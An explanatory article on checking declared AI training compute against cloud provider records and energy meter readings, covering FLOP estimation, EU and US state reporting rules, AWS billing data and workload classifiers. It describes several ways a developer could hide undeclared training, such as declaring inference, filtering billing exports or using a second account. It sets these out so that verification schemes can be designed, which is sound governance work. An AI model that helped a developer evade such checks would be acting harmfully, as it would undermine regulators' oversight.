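# Checking declared AI training runs against cloud records and energy measurements

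## What is compared with what

Reconciling declared training runs with independent records is a proposed way to check how much computing power goes into training AI models. A developer declares its training runs to an outside body, which looks for undeclared computation by comparing the declaration with the data centre operator's records and with measurements of the electricity used there. If the method works, a government (or a rival country) can rely on a statement about training without having to trust the developer.

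Checks focus on computation because it leaves physical traces. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and the copies are hard to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips, by contrast, are physical objects in buildings, use a lot of power and do a measurable amount of work. Lawmakers have already tied legal duties to the amount of computation, with thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

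### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. For a language model, each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips take a batch of text, divided into word fragments called tokens, and compute the model's prediction of each next token. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model's layers from the errors in those predictions and compute whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. They then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and go on to the next batch.

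*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a large run as hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months, through thousands or millions of these updates. By early 2025, frontier development used close to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The chips split the work, so they have to pool their results before the weights can change, and no step can finish until the slowest chip does. Training therefore alternates between heavy computation at high power and communication at low power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

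Inference is the use of a finished model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass, and the weights stay as they are.

Most of the computation in training happens in the backward pass. In a forward pass, each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass needs two calculations of that size for each layer, one to find the correction to the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. That adds four operations, so training takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with two for inference. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind the research institute's database of AI models, uses the same one-to-two ratio of forward to backward computation.

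Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computation already went to inference. A single answer takes little computation, but popular models serve enormous numbers of people. An obvious way to hide a training run is therefore to claim that the chips are running inference for customers.

### Two estimates of the same run

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Cloud use is usually billed in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip in use or reserved for an hour. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak rate and its utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieves. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and the network, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

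There are two standard ways to estimate the computation in a run. One starts from the model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The other starts from the hardware:

training computation = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the training ran for 35 days on 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, it used 8.4 million chip-hours. The second formula then also gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

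The estimates agree here because the example fixes utilisation at 40%. An outsider who sees only the bill for 8.4 million chip-hours doesn't know the utilisation. At 30%, the same bill corresponds to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50% to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, so over the ordinary range the run could be on either side of the 10²⁵ line. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model where it can, but this method relies on the developer to supply the parameter and token counts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the formula counts only the active part.

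The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts either method and asks for an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. The annex estimates six models from their architecture and two from their hardware, but none both ways. One estimate is enough for a provider to work out which side of a threshold it is on, but checking the provider requires both estimates, made by different parties.

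### Who holds which record

The developer trains the model. The operator controls the chips, and may be a cloud provider that rents them out or the developer itself, in its own data centre. The reconciler is the outside body that compares declared training runs with cloud records and energy measurements. Much of the technical literature calls it the "verifier" and the party under inspection the "prover". A government makes the rules and decides how to respond to violations. In domestic oversight it backs the reconciler, but under an international agreement it may itself be inspected, along with the companies on its territory.

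The reconciler has three sources to work with. The table shows roughly what each would hold for the run above.

| Source | Who controls it | Content for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer, sometimes with the operator | 200 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Operator's records | The cloud provider, or the developer in its own data centre | 10,000 H100 chips for 35 days, 8.4 million chip-hours |
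| Energy measurement | Whoever installs and guards the meter | About 11.6 gigawatt-hours at full rated power |

The energy figure follows Epoch AI's method, which multiplies 700 watts per chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads. The method assumes that every chip draws its full rated power throughout the run, so a real run would probably use less energy.

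A declaration can be a few lines long or extremely detailed. Baker and colleagues want organisations to declare the large clusters they own and what they do with them, including model weights, data and code. No company would simply hand those over, so the proposal relies on technology that lets the reconciler run tests on the material without being able to copy it.

The value of an energy measurement depends on who controls the sensor. Chips and servers report their own power draw, temperature and memory use (telemetry), but these readings pass through machines the operator controls, so they belong with the operator's records. Kimpson and colleagues base their case for outside meters on this distinction. They argue that logging on the chip requires trust in hardware the operator controls, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes require trust in the operator's staff, while a power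 meter clamped to an input cable and secured against tampering requires neither. They think network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, also require trust. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about taps because they imagine devices that both sides have vetted. The two papers share an author, and the difference seems to be about who builds and guards the tap.

Separate ownership makes a false declaration harder to support with matching evidence. A developer can write any number in its own declaration, but it needs the operator's help to make the invoices match. To make an outside meter match, it has to change what the chips do, which may cost money or take time. Suppose a false declaration has a one-in-five chance of passing the check against the operator's records and the same chance of passing the check against the meter. If the two checks fail independently, the declaration passes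 both only one time in twenty-five. If the developer controls both the records and the meter, the second check adds almost nothing.

Developers and cloud operators may be less independent of each other than the table suggests. Google, Meta and Amazon have their own data centres, and Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major developers of large models were subsidiaries of the three biggest cloud companies or had computing partnerships with them. An operator with a large stake in a developer's success is not a neutral source of records about that developer.

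The checks don't have to be unbeatable, though. Shavit assumes a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A substantial chance of exposure may be enough to deter such a party.

### What a mismatch can mean

*Did the declared work run?* A developer might declare a training run that never took place to hide what its chips were really doing. Comparing totals won't expose this, because the developer can choose a size for the invented run that makes the totals match. The reconciler needs evidence that only a real run produces. In Shavit's design, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the training: the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The reconciler repeats parts of the training from the transcript and checks that they produce the saved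 weights.

*Was there more work than declared?* Suppose that the operator in the example had billed 12 million chip-hours instead of 8.4 million. The run may have gone badly and achieved 28% utilisation, a little under the usual range. Or it may have achieved 40% as declared, and the other 3.6 million chip-hours went into something else, enough for another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The two totals would be the same either way. The rules also create innocent gaps, because the Commission lets providers leave out failed experiments, model evaluations and calculations repeated to save memory, all of which use chip time. Compute accounting can narrow the gap by comparing every confirmed use of a cluster with what the cluster could have done. It follows Shavit's idea that proving which runs took place helps show that a forbidden run did not.

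*Was it the declared kind of work?* All the totals can agree even when the declaration is false. At two operations per weight per token, the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the example is also enough for 30 trillion tokens of inference on the same model. A developer who trained the model and declared inference could therefore report the right chips, hours and electricity. The pattern over time might reveal the false declaration. Kimpson and colleagues set this case up as a statistical test of whether the facility is running its declared inference or a training run has taken its place.

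Baker and colleagues divide the problem a little differently. They treat a false description of the work as another inaccurate declaration, and they ask separately whether a truthfully declared model has the properties the rules require, such as a passed safety test. Chip-hours and electricity use provide little evidence about those properties. The researchers also ask whether undeclared clusters exist, which no comparison inside a known data centre can establish.

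In their framework, several checks on the same question reinforce one another, as in the one-in-twenty-five example. But a cheat needs to evade the checks on only one question, and will choose the one with the weakest checks. Excellent evidence that declared runs took place is of little use if nobody can detect undeclared ones. Small violations in several places can also add up to a large one.

### How much of this exists

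The two formulas are in routine use, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, but most of what is needed to use these to check an unwilling party is still being researched. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that methods relying on chips or sensors could probably be circumvented until there was substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews were the closest to ready.

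Measurements have since begun, at small scale. The current traces in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from one NVIDIA H200 NVL fitted with current sensors, far fewer chips than the thousands in a data center hall. Kimpson and colleagues study a whole facility, but with simulated power data. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (TIME, 2026), Perrigo describes the technology's developers as a small group of engineers.

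No developer, cloud provider or government has publicly shown a complete scheme that checks declarations, operator's records and outside energy measurements against one another at a working data centre. In a December 2026 forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched on again.

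## What developers must declare under existing law

Of the AI laws in the EU, California and New York, only the EU's requires developers to tell a regulator how much computation they used in training. California and New York use a computation threshold to decide which companies their laws cover, and companies calculate their own totals. The United States also had a federal reporting requirement for just under fifteen months. It covered the owners of large computing clusters as well as developers, and in that respect it was more useful for reconciliation than any law now in force.

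### The rescinded federal rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or built a cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its location and computing power. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

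The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry this out. The first, proposed in January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The second, proposed in September 2024, would have required US developers and cluster owners to file quarterly reports that also covered training planned for the next six months.

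With both rules in place, the department would have received figures from developers and cloud providers, but these figures would mostly have described different runs. The cloud rule covered foreign customers, while the reporting rule covered companies and people in the United States. The cluster reports might have been more helpful, since a known peak rate limits how much work a site can have done.

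President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act came into force in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its guidelines, the European Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example would exceed this threshold but would have been far below the American one.

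A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The first figure it receives is therefore usually a forecast. The provider gives this figure to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes how it was estimated. If the forecast is below the threshold, the provider must track the compute it actually uses, including any fine-tuning after release, and notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold.

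EU law also requires providers to draw up technical documentation for each model they put on the market and keep it up to date. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the contents, including the computation used, the training time, the number of data points and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see the documentation on request. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

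The Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other large developers have signed it. The form has entries for training time, computation and energy, and for the methods used to measure or estimate the last two. The European Commission presents the chapter containing the form as a way to meet the documentation duties, so a company that hasn't signed must still provide the same information.

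The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market, so a company that trained a very large model only for internal research would probably not have to report any of these figures to the Commission.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. It can fine a provider that failed to give a required notification. A package of amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these providers' duties. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the package also gave the AI Office powers to compel information and carry out inspections. The article describes these powers together with the office's new responsibility for AI systems built on general-purpose models, and it's unclear whether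 they would allow an inspector into a training cluster.

Checking a declared total would be a new kind of work for the office. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In late August, the Commission sent its first large round of questions to more than 30 companies, asking about their safety and security measures, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the rules.

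From the documentation, officials can multiply the parameters by the tokens and check whether the result matches the declared total. This would catch careless errors, but the developer supplies both counts and could falsify them to match the total. Access to the model would let the office confirm the parameter count, but the weights contain no reliable record of how many tokens the developer used. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has published a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that treats the verification of both declared and undeclared runs as an unsolved problem.

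Customers are also unlikely to notice a missing notification. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel that the Commission opened in July 2026 for complaints from companies that build products on general-purpose models. The channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. These companies also have no right to see the computation figure.

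The 10²⁵ threshold may change. An internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork but leave fewer declarations to check against cloud records and energy measurements.

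### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

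None of these documents has to include how much computation the training took, what hardware it ran on or how much energy it used. A company that believes it is below 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to tell anyone or show how it calculated that. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would have to find out the real total some other way, perhaps from an employee (the law protects whistleblowers).

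New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The registration identifies the company and its owners, so this office won't have a computation figure to check either.

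### What goes into the total

Two honest developers who do the same work can declare different totals if they count different things. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for a wider rule that includes nearly all the computation a developer uses on the project.

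Recomputation illustrates the difference. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when they are needed. Doing this for every layer adds roughly one extra forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per weight per token to eight without changing the resulting model. The Commission excludes the repeated work from the total, while Casper and colleagues want it included.

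Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, with full recomputation. An older model with 500 billion parameters generated 1.5 trillion tokens of candidate training text, and the developer kept only the best of it. The developer also abandoned an early run and used only the lessons learned from it. The table shows the computation in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Done by the chips | Commission's count | Casper and colleagues' count |
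|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Writing the candidate text | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Abandoned run | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **10.5** | **15.5** |

By the Commission's count, this model is just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The count includes all 1.5 trillion generated tokens, even those the developer discarded, because it had to generate them all to find the good ones. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. If the developer had published the generated text, the total for the same model would have been 9 × 10²⁴, and no notification would have been required.

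The gap between 10.5 × 10²⁴ and 15.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more awkward for anyone checking the declaration against other records, because 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear unaccounted for even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can create a larger gap. The Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had trained it partly on outputs from another of its models, R1, but didn't report what R1 had cost.

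Fine-tuning by the original provider always adds to the model's total training computation. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second company can't find out the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

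California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The statute doesn't mention recomputation, synthetic data or abandoned runs, so each company has to decide how to treat them.

The argument for a narrow count is that the threshold is meant to identify capable models, and an abandoned run doesn't make the final model more capable. Casper and colleagues object that developers will move work into whatever categories are exempt. They object for the same reason to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which exclude recomputation and discarded branches. They admit that their own rule requires judgement, because it is often unclear whether a piece of general research belongs to one model or another. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks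 to society, though that work uses chip time too.

The paper's best idea for reconciliation is probably the itemised report, in which developers would list each kind of work and justify each exemption in a form that an auditor could examine. The legal total could then stay narrow, and a reconciler could add the exempt items back before comparing the result with the cloud bill.

The Commission's 30% error margin comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, twice the synthetic-data compute that put it over the threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows the chip-hours but not the number format could misestimate the operation count by a factor of two.

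### How accurate the energy figure is

Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know a model's energy consumption to estimate it from the computational resources used. Such an estimate is good enough to give the public a rough idea of AI's electricity use, but it's nearly useless for checking the declared computation, because a provider that understates the computation will understate the energy by the same proportion.

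The annex also doesn't specify where to measure energy use. In the earlier example, a developer could in good faith declare 11.6 gigawatt-hours, which includes the rest of the server and the building's overheads, or 5.9 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone.

Developers who try to measure their energy use may still get it wrong. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared two common estimation tools with a plug-in energy meter. The ML Emissions Calculator multiplies running time by a fixed power figure for the processor, while CodeCarbon repeatedly reads the power sensors built into the processors. The meter sat between the wall socket and a single workstation with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, and a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each experiment. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for fifteen minutes each, and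 averaged three runs per model.

CodeCarbon tracked changes in actual consumption but underestimated it by 20–30%, because it doesn't measure losses in the power supply or parts of the machine that have no sensor. The calculator's errors ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. Fischer set it to assume 300 watts for the graphics card, while the whole machine drew up to 534 watts with the most demanding model. NVIDIA rates the card at 450 watts, so some of this error comes from a poor input. Both tools were much less accurate when the models ran on the workstation's CPU instead of its graphics card.

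CodeCarbon's error is easier to correct than the calculator's. If a tool always reads about 25% low on a given type of machine, someone can measure the shortfall once and adjust for it. Fischer suggests building such corrections into the tools. The calculator's error depends on the model, so no single correction would fix it.

These percentages can't be applied directly to a data centre, because Fischer tested only one machine, and only on inference. The experiments used 20 kilowatt-hours in total, and the example training run would use more than half a million times as much. But the percentages do show why the shortfall matters. If a developer declared 8.7 gigawatt-hours from software readings and the building's meter showed 11.6, the difference could be the software's ordinary shortfall, or a quarter of the electricity could be going to something undeclared. Fischer notes that plug-in meters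 wouldn't work for clusters, which would need power distribution units that measure each outlet.

Better methods may be coming. In May 2026, the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* listed 13 standards, tools and company reports on the energy and resource use of AI models. Four, including a Google report and a joint ISO and IEC technical report, cover only inference, and eight also cover training. One inference scheme, the AI Energy Score, uses CodeCarbon, so it may share CodeCarbon's underestimate.

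The most relevant entry for reconciliation is IEEE P7100, a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE. It covers energy in kilowatt-hours, computation per job and computation per kilowatt-hour, and includes ways to separate AI work from other computing on shared machines. If a developer reported all this, an outsider would have two linked figures to test, energy and computation. Like everything else on the list, the standard is voluntary. The G7 wants these figures to plan investment and use resources well, and those purposes don't require protection against a developer who is trying to deceive.

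The EU could make one method compulsory, but according to the note described by LexisNexis, energy reporting was among the matters the Commission would set aside in 2026.

### What a checkable declaration would contain

An outsider needs enough detail to make both estimates of the computation and to know which bills and meters to check. The table compares these needs with what current law requires. "EU" refers to the notification and the technical documentation. Neither California nor New York requires any of the fields in the table.

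| Field | Status in current law |
|---|---|
| Total training computation and how the developer estimated it | Present (EU) |
| Number of parameters | Present (EU) |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | Partly present (EU requires the number of data points) |
| Length of training | Present (EU) |
| Start and end dates | Absent |
| Type and number of chips, chip-hours and utilisation | Absent, unless the developer gives them to explain its estimate |
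| Number format | Absent |
| Data centre, operator and billing account | Absent |
| Energy used | Present (EU), but an estimate from computation is enough |
| Point of measurement and meter readings | Absent |
| Work left out of the legal total | Absent |
| Other work on the same chips | Absent |
| Saved versions of the model for re-execution | Absent |

The entry for tokens is easy to underestimate because a developer can train a model on the same text many times. The European Commission's guidelines include a worked example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens of text, which the developer went through 164 times. Training processed about 10 trillion tokens, so an official who put the dataset's size into the formula would get less than 1% of the true computation.

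Current EU declarations contain most of the information needed for the estimate from the model, but very little of what is needed for the estimate from the hardware, and only the hardware estimate could be confirmed by an operator's records. Without dates, a site and an account, someone checking a declaration wouldn't know which invoices to request, and a run spread over several providers would be even harder to trace.

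Some of the gaps might be closed without a new law. Annex XI also covers "other relevant details related to the training", and the Commission could read this to include chip-hours, dates and locations. Information about a cluster's other customers would be harder to include, because their work is unrelated to the model. Whoever checks the declaration would have to get that information from the cluster's operator.

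## What a cloud provider's records show

A cloud provider knows which machines a customer rented, for how long and where they were, because it bills for these things. It knows much less about what the customer did with the machines, so its records can confirm most of the hardware details in a declaration but very few of the details about the model.

### From reservation to bill

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is above the EU's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models but far below 10²⁵. The developer also declares that it used 512 H100 chips at Amazon Web Services (AWS) for 35 days at 39% utilisation, a total of 430,080 chip-hours.

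AWS rents out chips for jobs like this in "Capacity Blocks", reservations for a fixed period. In its regions for US government and regulated customers, AWS (2026) offers blocks of one to 64 servers for up to six months, and customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. Each server has eight H100s, so the largest block has 512, and the declared run would fill it.

The first record is the reservation. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, each offer comes with a start time, a location and a price, and the customer can specify the reservation's ID when starting the servers. Suppose the developer books 42 days to leave a margin. The reservation then fixes the type and number of chips, their location, and the earliest and latest dates the job can have run. AWS's user guide also describes how CloudTrail, the company's audit log, records reservation commands.

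Once the servers are running, they generate billing data. Customers can export this data with a separate line for each machine and hour, as AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* explains. The export has up to 125 columns, including the names of the account that used the machine and the account that pays for it. Another column, described in AWS's *Line item details*, gives the "Availability Zone", a label for one data centre or a group of neighbouring ones. AWS also records the type of operation, such as running a server. One version of the export includes the reservation's identifier, which links each hour to the original booking.

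The last record is the bill, which has separate lines for the used and unused time in a reservation, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. The developer in the example reserved 516,096 chip-hours, so the bill should show the equivalent of 430,080 used and 86,016 unused. The upfront payment appears in the month of purchase, which may be two months before the work. Someone who used the payment date instead of the hours to find the run could therefore look in the wrong month.

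| Declared field | Record to compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Account names, customer's identity documents | Confirmed, if the account is in the developer's name |
| Type and number of chips | Reservation, billing lines | Confirmed |
| Site | Availability Zone | Confirmed, to within a zone |
| Start and end dates | Hourly billing lines | Confirmed |
| Chip-hours | Line for used time | Confirmed |
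| Utilisation | Chip monitoring, if the provider collects it | Not confirmed by the bill |
| Total computation | None | Upper limit only |
| Parameters, tokens, number format | None | Not confirmed |
| Purpose of the job | None | Not confirmed |

At the H100's peak 16-bit rate, 430,080 chip-hours could produce at most 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The reconciler can therefore be sure that this job alone did not cross 10²⁵ FLOP, but can't tell whether the true figure was the declared 6 × 10²³.

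The largest Capacity Block of H100s, used for the full six months at 40% utilisation, would yield about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used as an example earlier needed 10,000 chips at once, or 20 such blocks. A developer working at that scale would probably negotiate its own contract with the provider, which would determine what the provider monitors.

### Giving a reconciler access

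The developer could export its own billing data and send the file to the reconciler. This is the simplest arrangement but also the least reliable. AWS shows customers how to filter rows out of an export, and gives the example of a company that wants to hide its discounts from its own business units. A developer could use the same method to leave out a cluster. Customers also keep the exports in storage they control, where somebody could edit them.

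Read-only access to the billing system would be better, as long as it covers the right account. Large customers group their accounts into an organisation, in which a management account can export everyone's usage and a member account can export only its own. A reconciler who could see only the member account that ran the declared job would find only that job. Usage can also be missing if an account has moved. If it joins a new organisation on the 15th of the month and then creates an export, that month's data starts on the 15th.

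The provider could also send the export directly and sign it digitally, so that the reconciler can detect any later change. A signature doesn't prove that the file was complete when it was signed, so the provider could also sign the query that produced the file or state the customer's total chip-hours separately.

None of these arrangements would reveal a second organisation that the developer had opened under another name. The provider could detect one only if it knew who its customers were.

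### Providers as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and investigate suspicious payments. Cloud providers could do the same for customers who use very large amounts of computation, and could cut off those who broke the rules.

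The main advantage of using cloud records is that providers already collect most of the data for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. The evidence for this comes from the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews with commercial ones. Few customers can afford a frontier training run, so providers could check those customers thoroughly without burdening the rest. A provider could compare its own records with the customer's declaration, without reading the customer's code or training data, and contact the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

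Identity records are probably the weakest of these. Providers hold customers' names, official documents, bank details, tax numbers and login IP addresses, but Heim and colleagues accept that customers can fake much of this. They suggest adopting "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client and its ultimate owners. This would be far too expensive for every cloud customer, but not for the few that rent tens of thousands of chips.

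The technical records are harder to fake. The table condenses the researchers' assessment of them.

| Record | What it indicates | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and network requested | What kind of job is possible | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Hours in use | Maximum computation | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw | Level of activity, perhaps training or inference | Some do | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
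| Traffic between servers | Which machines share a job, and how | Some do | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Chip and memory activity | Steady in training, usually variable in inference | Some do | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Operation counts by number format | Amount of computation | Rarely | Yes, at a moderate cost |
| Changes to weights in memory | Training | Not yet possible | Difficult |
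| Code, data and settings | What the job actually was | No | Unclear |

The first two rows are secure because the provider assigns the machines itself. The records lower down depend on what the customer's software does, so the customer can alter them by changing the software. Heim and colleagues expect most such changes to waste expensive computing time. This seems plausible, but it is their judgement, and they didn't run experiments to measure how much time would be wasted.

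A provider could estimate computation by applying the hardware formula to its billing data, or by using measurements such as the chips' counts of executed instructions, the flow of data to and from memory, or the power draw. The measurements are more precise, but even a perfect count of operations includes some unrelated to the declared job.

To identify the type of job, the provider would check several signs together. In 2024 the researchers expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns between servers and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers customers' questions would constantly have to exchange data over the internet, and providers already meter that traffic.

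In one proposed scheme, a provider first lists the clusters it rents out that are large enough for frontier training. It runs or simulates known jobs on them and uses the results to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. When a customer asks for one of these clusters, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the job is for. It then uses the thresholds or classifier to test the customer's declaration, and staff follow up doubtful cases.

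Providers could not check some fields in a declaration, because they are not supposed to look at a customer's code or data. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside some processors, including the H100, may partly solve this problem. A customer could use one to prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully validated these methods for real workloads.

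### The MIT Supercloud results

Heim and colleagues cite 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, as evidence that classifiers can work. That accuracy is high, but it doesn't measure what someone checking declared training runs against cloud records would need to know.

The data come from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on a system with 448 NVIDIA V100 chips. Sensors in each chip recorded its power draw, two temperatures, how busy the chip and its memory were, and how much memory was free or in use. Every job trained one of 26 variants of ten well-known neural networks. The challenge was to identify the variant from about one minute of readings.

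A minute of data contained 540 readings from each of the seven sensors. The most successful method reduced these to 28 numbers describing how much each sensor's readings varied and how the sensors rose and fell together. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, then used these numbers to identify the variant. It was right 93% of the time for minutes from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time for minutes from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that the opening minute is less distinctive because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data in the same way.

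Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% by using the whole recording. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and kept only the average or the spread of the readings in each. This is encouraging for reconciliation in one respect, because it suggests a provider could store a compact summary of a job and still recognise it later.

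But all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The classifiers learned to tell one network from another, and neither team tested them on telling training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mistakenly describes the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training.

The figure may also be a little too high for the task that Weiss and colleagues did attempt. A job that ran on several chips produced a recording for each, so the 3,430 jobs yielded 19,481 recordings. The researchers divided these at random into training and test sets for the classifier, and they don't mention keeping the recordings from each job together. Many of the test recordings were therefore probably very similar to training recordings from the same job.

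Nobody was trying to fool the classifier, either. Heim and colleagues note that the people who labeled the jobs had run most of them themselves, so the software was more uniform than a commercial provider would see, and that the experiments covered few sizes and types of hardware. They also worry that a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 permitted jobs, it would have to investigate or report innocent customers over 50 jobs. Later researchers have tested classifiers on newer chips and against deliberate attempts to disguise jobs.

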